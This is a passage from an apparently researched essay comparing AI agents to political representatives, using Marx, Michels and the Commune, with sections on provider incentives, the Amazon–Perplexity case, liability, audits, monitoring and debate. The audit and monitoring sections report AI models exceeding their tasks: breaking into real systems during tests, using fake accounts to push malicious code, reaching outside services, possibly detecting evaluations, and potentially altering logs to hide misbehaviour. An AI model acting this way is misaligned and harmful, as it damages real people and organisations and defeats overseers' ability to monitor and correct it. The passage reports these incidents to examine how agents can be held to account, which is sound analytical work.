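An agent's influence also depended on its underlying model. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those built on Mistral-Large had the least. Agents built on the other three models, from OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot, did not differ significantly in influence. When Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of Google's own models, the gap between models was smaller but the other effects remained.

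With nearly 6,000 discussions, even a slight advantage can be statistically significant, so these results don't mean that the best agent simply wins. The citizens were also simulated. But the researchers assigned models and instructions at random, so it's fairly clear that these caused the differences. A small advantage could add up if the same people had it in every discussion.

In Anthropic's office market, people with a weaker agent got worse prices and hardly noticed. Here they would get less of the budget they wanted and would find it even harder to notice, because nobody can say what the group would have decided if their agent had been better. Users could respond by telling their agents to be long-winded and stubborn. If everyone did this, the discussion would get worse and nobody would gain, except perhaps people who could afford a better model.

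Lavi's proposal avoids some of this, because every bot has one vote however well it argues. A rich citizen's better model might choose more wisely on her behalf, but it couldn't reduce the weight of her neighbour's vote. The greater danger with voting is that many bots could share a default that decides the bill. Discussion among agents can reveal disagreements that a vote would hide, but it gives more influence to skilled and persistent agents. Anyone designing such a system has to decide which of these risks is worse for the public it serves.

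### People who would rather go themselves

Anthis and colleagues also ran a version with 746 real people, who each tried three ways of setting a budget. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On a scale of 1 to 10, their average ratings were 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1, respectively.

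People liked having an agent more than leaving everything to one system, and liked taking part themselves even more. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion. On the 10-point scale, they closed only about half of it (0.8 of 1.5 points). Participants rated the agents' discussion about as fair as their own, though. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried, they split evenly.

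Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said themselves. Yet differences in these judgements explained almost none of their preference for taking part directly. The agents were accurate as far as participants could tell, and making them more accurate would probably not have removed this preference.

They may have enjoyed the discussion more than the interview, but being present also gave them a chance to think again. Their own budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent did, a small but statistically significant difference. Revel and Pénigaud distinguish two qualities that a picture of public opinion can have. People can recognise themselves in it, and it can come from people who have reflected on their views in the light of other people's. An agent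 might achieve the first for someone who never reads what it wrote, but the second requires her to be involved. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* similarly argues that nobody develops civic virtue by handing politics over to an agent.

One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." The agent may well have described her priorities correctly, since most participants thought theirs had, but she complained that it hadn't stood up for those priorities.

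## Can a representative become independent of those it represents?

Marx thought that after December 1851 the French had a representative that seemed too strong to answer to anyone, the opposite problem from that of the participant whose agent was too weak and got steamrolled. The last chapter of the *18th Brumaire* describes how the French executive acquired staff, money and purposes of its own. This partly explains how a representative becomes a master, which the need for a representative doesn't explain by itself.

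### A machine that every revolution improved

Marx traces the French state back to the absolute monarchy, which took over the powers of feudal lords and turned their holders into paid officials. The revolution of 1789 abolished local and provincial powers to create one nation, which gave the central government more to do. Whenever people had a common interest, such as a bridge, a schoolhouse or a village's shared land, the state took control of it and gave it to officials. The parties that fought over the state never tried to shrink it, because they regarded it as the prize. The parliamentary republic strengthened it further to use against the left, and Bonaparte then used it against parliament.

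Small farms also helped the state become independent. They left no local lords between the peasants and the prefect. Peasant families also had more sons than the land could support, and many of those sons wanted government jobs, so the peasants supplied the state with clerks as well as taxes.

Bonaparte also had to provide for his followers. Marx says he bought the soldiers with whisky and sausages and had to keep supplying the sausages. One of his first financial measures restored officials' salaries to their old level. Marx explains that Bonaparte needed "an artificial caste" alongside the real classes, whose members depended on his regime for their living. His old companions from the Society of December 10 took a percentage of the money that passed through the government.

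Bonaparte wanted to look like the benefactor of every class, but Marx says he "cannot give to one without taking from another". Public works gave people jobs but raised taxes. To lower taxes, the government cut the interest on its bonds from 5 to 4.5 per cent, which hurt middle-class bondholders. It compensated the middle class by halving the tax on wine bought wholesale, but doubled the tax on wine bought by the glass or bottle, which is how poorer people bought it.

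Marx's remark that Bonaparte could not give to one class without taking from another is true of the wine tax but not of everything a government does. A railway can benefit the investor, the builder and the farmer who ships cattle on it. Marx expected Bonaparte's contradictory favours to turn every class against him, yet the Empire lasted until 1870 and fell in a war with Prussia.

### Whose state was it?

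Marx says that the state under Bonaparte only seemed completely independent. It was "not suspended in the air", because Bonaparte represented the peasants. A few pages later he adds that Bonaparte saw it as his job to protect "bourgeois order". Readers have therefore disagreed about whom this state served, and Jessop surveys their answers.

The political theorist Ralph Miliband found two theories of the state in Marx. In the first, the state is normally the instrument of the ruling class. In the second, it sometimes gains some autonomy from all classes while still serving one of them. Nicos Poulantzas thought such autonomy was normal under capitalism. Because capitalists compete with one another, a state with some autonomy from them can better organise their common interests, and can also win support from other classes. On this reading, which Jessop also associates with Hal Draper, Bonaparte's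 state was unusual only because it arose in unusual circumstances. At the other extreme, the literary critic Jeffrey Mehlman saw a state "emptied of its class contents".

Poulantzas can explain why a government would jail bourgeois politicians while granting railway concessions to bourgeois investors. But if both helping and injuring the bourgeoisie count as serving it, it is hard to imagine what evidence would count against his theory. Mehlman's reading has trouble explaining how the railways were financed. When investors did not come forward, Bonaparte had to make the Bank of France lend against railway shares, and in return he released it from having to publish a weekly report. A state with no ties to any class would not have needed to make this bargain.

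After the coup, no class could give Bonaparte orders or easily remove him. But he still needed taxes from the peasants, capital from investors and obedience from soldiers. A ruler who has escaped the control of the represented but still needs them has some reason to treat them tolerably. Cancelling the forest fines cost him little and may have won him a good deal of goodwill.

### Officials and spokesmen

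Bonaparte took power over people who, in Marx's view, had no organisation. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that organised people also end up ruled by their leaders. His main example was his former party, the German Social Democratic Party, which had strong reasons to be democratic.

Michels wrote "Who says organization, says oligarchy" to sum up how party officials become independent of the members who appoint them. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot settle its daily business in a meeting, so the members appoint officials. The officials learn about budgets, law and parliamentary procedure until ordinary members can no longer judge their work. They also control the party's money and newspapers. A metalworker who has become an editor does not want to return to the metalworks, so he starts to protect the organisation that pays him, even when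 a risky strike would serve the members better.

If Michels was right, the peasants could not have escaped a master by organising. But in *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an exception, the American printers' union, which had two lasting parties and whose members regularly voted leaders out. They attributed this partly to the printers' clubs and friendships, through which members could discuss the union without going through its officials. The back-room clubs of the Var were independent of the prefect in much the same way. So Michels found a strong tendency, but members can resist it when they can talk to one another outside the official channels.

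Pierre Bourdieu's essay *Delegation and Political Fetishism* (1984) describes another way a representative gains power. Bourdieu argues that a spokesman also creates the group that appoints him, because scattered individuals cannot act as one until somebody speaks in their name. People with money and education can often speak for themselves, while people without them must either stay silent or rely on a delegate. Once the delegate has the position, people forget that his authority came from them, and he can present his own words as the group's and treat criticism of himself as an attack on it.

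The plebiscite of 1851 illustrates Bourdieu's account. Millions of men handed in a printed "yes" for different reasons, and Bonaparte became the only person who could announce what the French people had meant. The account fits less well for groups such as the villagers of the Var, who had been meeting for years before any republican spoke for them.

Bourdieu's argument that representatives create the groups they speak for fits the companies better than it fits an AI agent buying insurance for a household, which exists without the agent. The companies sometimes claim to speak for all "users" or "customers". Nobody asked these people to form a group, and they have no easy way to contradict whoever speaks in their name.

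### The agent, the provider and the shop

The agent itself is a poor candidate for Bonaparte's role. It has no salary to protect and no companions to support, so it lacks the motive that Michels found in party officials. Training may teach a model to please its grader, but the provider chooses the grader. The provider also collects any commission, and its staff and investors depend on the business for income. The platform, a third party, runs the shop or website where the agent acts and decides what the agent can see and do there. One company may be both provider and platform.

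Advertising is the most obvious reason for a provider to diverge from its users. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) says that Google earned more than $260 billion from advertising in 2024, and that advertisements could help pay for language models too. American consumer regulators consider an advertisement deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent advice. A label can prevent this on a page of search results, but an agent that buys something without showing its user the options has nowhere to put one. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that a chatbot could put an advertiser first without the user knowing.

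Sponsorship changes what models recommend, at least in experiments. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, then added a user prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), which removed the effect on every model. The researchers worried about one exception, a harmful sponsored product, for which they thought neither educating users nor comparison sites would help.

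This is encouraging, because a user can ask for a comparison without knowing anything about the product. But she has to suspect the recommendation first, and people hand shopping to an agent partly to avoid reading tables. The agent also chooses what goes into the table. A provider can also influence a purchase through the questions its agent asks, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines with simulated shoppers. For example, an agent that never asks about the old pipe can recommend the £300 policy even if everything in its table is accurate.

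A provider may also act for both sides of a sale, as Anthropic did in its office market. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes a representative, who acts for one party, from a go-between, who moves between the parties. A lawyer should be a representative, while a matchmaker is a go-between. Each person in the office market had a separate agent with separate instructions, so the agents were representatives even though one company had made them all.

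Suppose the provider of such a market took a commission of 10 per cent from the seller. If the seller's agent held out for $65 instead of $60, the provider would earn another 50 cents, but if the buyer walked away it would lose $6. The provider would therefore prefer a quick sale to a good price, even though the seller pays it. Human agents have the same incentive. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson (2008) found that American estate agents who sold their own houses left them on the market about nine and a half days longer than clients' comparable houses, and sold them for nearly 4 per cent more.

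Sometimes an agent serves its user at someone else's expense. A reader whose agent summarises a newspaper never sees the newspaper's advertisements. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes the resulting conflict, in which publishers want their advertisements shown, readers don't want to see them, and providers earn nothing by passing them on. The paper considers splitting the revenue between publisher and provider, or requiring agents by law to carry the advertisements. Marx's remark about Bonaparte holds quite well here, because publishers still have to pay their journalists.

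### Agents that work only for the user

Kapoor and colleagues expect most successful agents to be "platform agents", which large technology companies control and design to serve their own business. These companies already have the users and the data, and they need to earn back billions in investment. Their agents would have far more information about each user than a website does, and the user would have fewer occasions to look at the options herself.

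They propose an alternative, the "agent advocate", which acts only for its user. It would run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see and control what it did with her data. When two people did business, each would have an advocate, so neither would depend on a go-between with interests of its own. Advocates could also do some of the work of organising users, which people rarely do themselves because it takes too much effort.

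This would require capable models whose weights anyone can download, so that small companies don't have to rely on a model that a rival could withdraw. Governments would have to fund public models and computing power, and regulators would have to stop platforms from shutting advocates out. Each advocate would need a credential stating its main abilities and who is answerable for it. Clearing houses, like those that settle payments, would watch for fraud and for agents that colluded against their users.

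Kapoor and colleagues admit that a company that starts by building advocates may later switch to platform agents, because it faces the same incentives as other companies. They also accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that many people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent. They answer that making agents more like advocates is worthwhile even if the result is imperfect.

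That seems right about commissions, which an advocate could replace with a flat fee. But a model running at home keeps whatever defaults it learned in training, and the household still can't check its choices. The fee may also be a problem. A household can pay a £34 commission without noticing, but an advocate that openly charged £34 would look expensive beside an agent that seemed free.

### May a shop turn an agent away?

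An advocate can do little if platforms refuse to deal with it. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI search company, has become an important test of whether platforms may refuse. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop. Comet loads Amazon's page on the user's computer, like any browser. The Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

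In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon an order against the Assistant, but temporary stays during the appeal kept it from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw the order out. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids people to access a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. They wrote that "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

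The ruling is narrow. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

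Amazon then changed its approach. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), it filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. So a user's agent that shops on Amazon the way the Assistant does is not breaking federal hacking law, but the courts have not settled whether Amazon can use its terms of service to keep it out.

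Amazon and Meta both claim to be protecting customers. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store people's login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon has good reason to worry about stolen passwords, but its complaint about personalisation is partly about losing influence over what people buy.

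In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) analyse who should decide whether a person may use an agent in her own account. If the platform decides, it can wait until a provider has spent money adapting an agent to the site, then threaten to exclude the agent unless the provider shares the gains. Providers foresee this and invest too little. If the user decides, providers have too little reason to prevent harm to other people, such as leaks of their data. Zhang and Xu prefer a third arrangement, in which a platform must admit any agent that meets a set safety standard and may refuse the rest. Their simulations show how this could work but don't estimate its effects in any real dispute.

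An agent could meet that standard and still choose badly for its user. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning has a similar gap. Treating the agent's visit as the user's own may be sensible in hacking law, but the Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user, so the ruling doesn't settle who decides what goes into the basket.

### When the represented are no longer needed

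Bonaparte could ignore the peasants' orders, but he still needed their taxes and their sons as soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if rulers and companies no longer needed people. They argue that states and economies serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who will obey it, and companies need workers and customers. As AI systems take over this work, people would lose bargaining power even if they kept the vote. This could happen without any system seizing power, as each employer or ministry chose AI because it was cheaper and better than a human worker. The process could also reinforce itself, because companies that no longer needed people could lobby for laws that suited them.

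This is a better argument than Marx's for the claim that dependence turns a representative into a master, because it explains why the master would stop caring about those he represents. Dependence is dangerous when only one side can leave. A villager who needs a doctor is not therefore his subject, especially if the doctor also needs patients.

In a reply to the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this outcome seems implausible if developers learn to make individual AI systems do what their designers intend at little extra cost. People could then ask their own systems how to avoid losing influence, and act on the advice while they still had some influence. Kulveit and colleagues think that good individual systems would not be enough, because competition can push people into choices that none of them want. For example, a shopkeeper with an excellent AI adviser may still have to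 replace his staff with AI if a competitor has done so.

Greenblatt's reply also assumes that the adviser works for the person who asks. If the adviser's provider benefits from her dependence, she may get poor advice on that subject. On the other hand, the disempowerment argument depends on AI replacing human work, which has only partly happened. Providers in 2026 still need users, as customers or as an audience for advertisers, so most are closer to Bonaparte's position than to that of a ruler who needs nobody.

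Users may also lose the ability to do the work themselves, and so need their agents more. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or patients may explain some of the fall.

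Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The loss therefore depends on how a provider designs the system, and a provider that wants users to stay has no obvious reason to choose the version that teaches them.

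The household with the old pipe has less skill to lose, since it never knew much about insurance. The loss matters more among people who check work on others' behalf, such as OpenAI's expert testers. If brokers, doctors and testers rely on the same models as everyone else, fewer people will be able to notice when something is wrong.

### One user can leave alone

A peasant who regretted voting "yes" in 1852 could do nothing about it by himself, but someone who regrets her choice of AI agent can quickly cancel it. The agent can harm her by wasting her money or leaking her messages, but it has no soldiers to make her obey it.

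No one elects an AI agent. Its provider can boast about how many users it has, but it cannot claim that they voted to be governed. The provider can also alter or withdraw the agent because it built it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, whereas no one could alter Bonaparte in this way. An ordinary shopping agent is therefore unlikely to come to rule its user by its own efforts, but the company that can retrain it keeps a good deal of power.

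The freedom to leave gives people only limited protection. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that about six million people with home or motor insurance were paying high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their level of risk. Insurers had been raising prices year after year for customers who were unlikely to switch. Any of these customers could have left, but the regulator eventually had to ban the practice.

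An agent could solve that problem by comparing insurers every year. But the household might then find the agent harder to leave than any insurer. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an agent that has learned from years of a user's dealings will serve her much better than a new one, and note that ChatGPT can already draw on all of a user's past conversations. They don't measure how much this discourages people from switching. The effect may be weaker than they fear, since a user can explain her preferences to a new agent in ordinary language, and a rule that let her take her records with her would make switching easier still.

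People also need a reason to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to go, so those who stay lose their best critics. A user who discovers a hidden commission and quietly cancels protects herself, but the agent goes on charging everyone else.

Leaving an agent is also different from leaving a platform. A household tired of Muse can choose among several other assistants. If Amazon succeeds in blocking them all, a household that wants an agent to shop there will have to use Amazon's own.

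## How can people who cannot judge an agent hold it to account?

Users can cancel an AI agent in a minute, and in 1871 Marx praised a government that seemed to give voters a similar power over their politicians. After the Empire fell in the war with Prussia, Paris broke with the new national government and elected its own council, the Commune, which ruled the city from March until the army crushed it in the last week of May. In *The Civil War in France*, an address he wrote that May, Marx called the Commune the direct opposite of Bonaparte's empire, partly because of how it controlled the people who acted for it.

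### Delegates on a workman's wage

The wards of Paris elected the councillors and could dismiss them at short notice. Police, judges and other officials would be just as easy to dismiss, and everyone from the councillors down would earn a workman's wage. The Commune had only a rough plan for the rest of France. The villages of each district would send delegates to an assembly in the main town, and these assemblies would send deputies to Paris. Every delegate would carry formal instructions, the *mandat impératif*, and his constituents could recall him at any time.

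These rules address complaints Marx had made in the *18th Brumaire*. Instructions and recall would keep deputies from diverging from their voters between elections, and low pay would keep officials from becoming a caste that lived off the state. He now wrote that under a parliament, people decided every few years "which member of the ruling class was to misrepresent the people". The Commune's voters would behave more like an employer, who generally picks the right man for a job and quickly corrects any mistake.

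An employer can correct a hiring mistake only if he notices it. A baker can see that the new man has burnt the bread. But the French businessmen of 1851 were employers too, and they still blamed their deputies for the slump. Marx doesn't explain how the Commune's voters would have done better.

Marx also wavers about the peasants. Under the Commune, they would have instructed their own delegates, but they would also have come under the "intellectual lead" of the towns, where the workers would be "the natural trustees of their interests". Marx doesn't say whether the peasants' instructions or the workers' judgement should prevail if the two conflict. His argument is stronger when he lists benefits of the Commune that a peasant could have checked for himself: no conscription, cheaper government, and a notary paid by salary instead of fees.

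The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, Marx's rival in the workers' movement, thought that no such rules would help. In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), he argued that workers who become representatives cease to be workers, look down on ordinary workers from the height of the state, and end up representing only themselves. He also objected that if educated socialists governed because they understood society scientifically, they would form a small new aristocracy, and the people, who lacked this knowledge, would have no part in government.

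Marx copied long extracts from the book into a notebook in 1874 and 1875 and argued with them. In these notes, first published in 1926 as *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, he replies that a worker in government remains a worker, just as a factory owner remains a capitalist when he joins the town council. This is a poor comparison, since the factory owner still has his factory. Marx's better example is the manager of a workers' cooperative. Once classes have disappeared, he says, dividing up the work of administration becomes "a business matter, that gives no one domination".

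A cooperative's members can probably hold their manager to account, because they do the work themselves and can see when he is running the cooperative badly. The example therefore doesn't answer Bakunin's second objection, which concerns people who can't see when those in charge are doing badly. Marx's only reply to that objection is that his followers used the phrase "scientific socialism" merely to distinguish their socialism from the utopian kind.

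The user of an AI agent can already apply two of the Commune's three rules, since she can instruct the agent however she likes and recall it whenever she wants. Neither helps her much with home insurance. Most households with the £300 policy never have a slow leak, so they have no reason to recall the agent. A household would have to know that some policies exclude slow leaks before it could tell the agent to find one that covers them.

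The wage rule is more promising because it removes one reason for making bad decisions, so it works even when nobody can spot them. An AI agent has no wage to limit, but its provider could charge a flat fee and take no commission. Honest mistakes would be as common as before and would need other remedies.

### A duty to be loyal

Courts have long dealt with people who depend on someone they can't supervise. Kolt explains that under American common law an agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. The agent may not profit from deals made for the principal, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for personal ends. The agent also owes a duty of care, which concerns the quality of the work. According to Gabison and Xian, when a service harms someone, courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care.

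A duty of loyalty suits an ignorant user well. She doesn't have to list everything the agent must not do, because the duty covers what her instructions leave out. A lawyer can also prove a breach without knowing anything about insurance. If the agent's provider took a secret commission, it broke the duty even if the policy was good, and the evidence is in the bank records. To prove a lack of care, by contrast, somebody has to show that a competent broker would have asked about the pipes.

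Kolt mentions a stricter version, adapted from a proposal for privacy law, in which the law presumes an agent disloyal until the agent explains how its actions served the user. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agent rather than the user. But the explanation would come from the agent or its provider, and a user who can't judge the purchase may not be able to judge the explanation either.

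Lawyers and economists usually back such duties with incentives, monitoring and penalties, and Kolt argues that all three work less well when the agent is software. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates how incentives normally work with the example of a gold mine owner who can't see how hard a miner digs. The miner makes a rich find two times in three if he works hard and one time in three if he idles. A fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard. If the owner pays him $100 for each rich find, hard work becomes worth the effort, and the owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

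The bonus works because everybody can see the gold. A household that rewarded its agent for good insurance would have to wait years for a leak to show whether the insurance was good, and in the meantime it would probably reward low prices. A bonus also has no effect on an AI agent unless somebody has designed the agent to seek one. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program with its own money to protect would have the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent. Many of an AI agent's failures come from incompetence, which a bonus can't fix.

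Monitoring agents was hard before AI, because people hire agents for knowledge they lack themselves. AI agents make it harder, since they can make more decisions in an hour than a person could review in a week. It also makes little sense to ask people to supervise a system built to do the job better than they can. Penalties are a problem too, because nobody can imprison an AI agent and a fine would not deter it.

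These are good reasons not to rely on punishing or rewarding the software, but they apply much less to the company behind it, which has money and a reputation to lose. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit in treating an agent as its user's tool, the duty of loyalty would have to fall on a company anyway, because a tool can't owe loyalty. Kolt raises the harder question of whom the company should be loyal to. The company may run both the buyer's and the seller's agents in the same sale, and he doubts that single-minded loyalty to users is the right aim, since an agent can serve its user by harming others.

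### Who pays for the leak

Someone has to enforce a duty, and a provider that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Gabison and Xian describe several routes to liability. If the law treats an agent as a product, anyone harmed by a defect can sue any company in the supply chain, often without having to show negligence. If the law treats it as a service, they usually have to show that someone was negligent. One argument for making providers liable is that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. Users are badly placed to find defects and couldn't repair the model if they found one.

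Liability has a great advantage over recall because it can protect people who never notice a problem. Suppose 10,000 households with old pipes use the same agent, and the insurer behind the £300 policy pays the provider £16 more in commission than its competitor does. The provider gains £160,000 a year by steering them all to that policy. About 50 of the households will have a slow leak that costs £12,000 to repair. If just 14 of them sue successfully, the provider has to pay £168,000 and would have done better to be honest, even if the other 9,986 households do nothing.

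Those 14 still have to discover that a better policy was on sale and that the agent should have chosen it. They also need a loss large enough to justify suing. Overpaying for groceries by £100 a year isn't enough, unless users have pooled their records and sue together. Liability can also correct one fault and leave another, as it did in the simulated market where the GPT-5.1 experts kept overcharging.

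Current liability rules may also give companies the wrong incentive. A person's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control he had over it, so Kolt warns that a company could reduce its liability by making its agents more autonomous. Several companies usually contribute to one agent, and each can blame the others. Gabison and Xian note that a user can also be liable to third parties for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly, which is hard on someone who uses it because she can't judge the work.

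Providers object that they can't foresee what people will do with an agent, so they can't estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian answer that lawmakers should first make clear who has which rights, and providers and users can then divide the risk by contract. Two companies might well do that, but a household that didn't notice the exclusion in its insurance policy probably won't notice the one in its provider's terms of service.

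### Auditors

The household could also rely on a professional auditor to examine the agent. Economists distinguish between screening, in which a buyer tests a product, and signalling, in which a seller supplies evidence of its quality. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies this distinction to companies choosing a model. A company can screen models with benchmark tests, and a developer can signal quality by publishing a model card, which describes a model and its known faults. A household cannot screen an agent very well, so an auditor has to do it on the household's behalf.

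Some of the best evidence about AI audits comes from a series of security failures in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had found these cases by using AI to search about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records. Staff came across them in August while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth break-in. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

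In this case the audit had an effect before the auditor had read anything. Anthropic had already gone looking for its own failures and published what it found, yet it overlooked one until it had to prepare its files for somebody else. (The larger search then relied on Claude to check Claude.)

Auditors often depend on the companies they examine. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, they worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or censor the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say its comments changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future. But a reader who sees only the reviews a company has allowed can't tell whether it blocked others.

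The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, doesn't need a company's permission to exist, but its own tests can go wrong. In July 2026 it asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs it took actions beyond the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported the incident and paused its riskiest tests. It added live monitoring and controls on internet access before resuming most of its work, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

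On 23 October Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of what the model had done. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training could explain it, or the newer models could have detected that they were being tested. Most readers can't settle that question, but they can see from the two reports that it is open, which they might not have learned from one.

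These auditors all looked for break-ins and attacks, so an agent could pass all their tests and still buy the wrong insurance policy for a house with an old pipe. Consumer organisations such as Which? come closer to checking for that kind of mistake, but they test a few products at a time, and an agent makes new decisions every day.

### One agent checks another

Only another machine can keep up with an agent's daily decisions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one advanced AI agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. A household could have a second agent read the first one's work and ask about the pipes.

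Monitors do catch some misbehavior. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says that models in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs. In one case at OpenAI, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot, and a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Rein warns that such records are useful only if the agent can't alter them, so developers should protect the logging software as carefully as any other security system.

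Rauba and colleagues explain why the second agent may not be much better off than the user. An agent that supervises other agents doesn't see everything they have read, can't inspect how they reach their decisions, and often gets an explanation written afterwards. Monitoring assumes that the supervisor can check the work with little effort. When checking the work is as hard as doing it, the supervising agent has the same problem as the household, although it knows more about insurance.

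A checker can also miss the same kinds of mistakes that the first agent makes. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in every 100 purchases, and a second agent catches 80 per cent of mistakes. If it catches every kind equally well, 2 mistakes remain. But if both agents run on similar models, the second might miss 5 of the 10 because it would have made them itself. If it catches 80 per cent of the other 5, 6 mistakes remain. The user, who has been told that the checker catches 80 per cent, may trust the purchases more than she should. Kolt makes the same point about trust, and adds that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't by itself prevent them.

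AISI has encountered this difficulty with a monitor that looks for models cheating in its tests. It tried the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already found, to estimate how many it misses, and it treats the resulting counts as minimums. AISI also describes a model that, while trying to solve an impossible task, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

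### Two advisers who disagree

The user could also listen to two agents argue and decide for herself, rather than trust a second agent's verdict. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. It could help because judging an objection is usually easier than thinking of it. Suppose one agent argues for the £300 policy and another for the £340 one. The user may never have heard of the £300 policy's exclusion for slow leaks, but the second agent has a reason to mention it, and she can judge whether it matters because she knows how old her pipes are.

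Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate helps people correct their judgments, in five experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe the false statement that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. The participants picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

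| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows are unlikely to be due to chance, but the change in the third row easily could be. It is therefore too early to say that people learned something from a debate that they could apply elsewhere.

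*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence also rose about twice as much with the single adviser as with debate.

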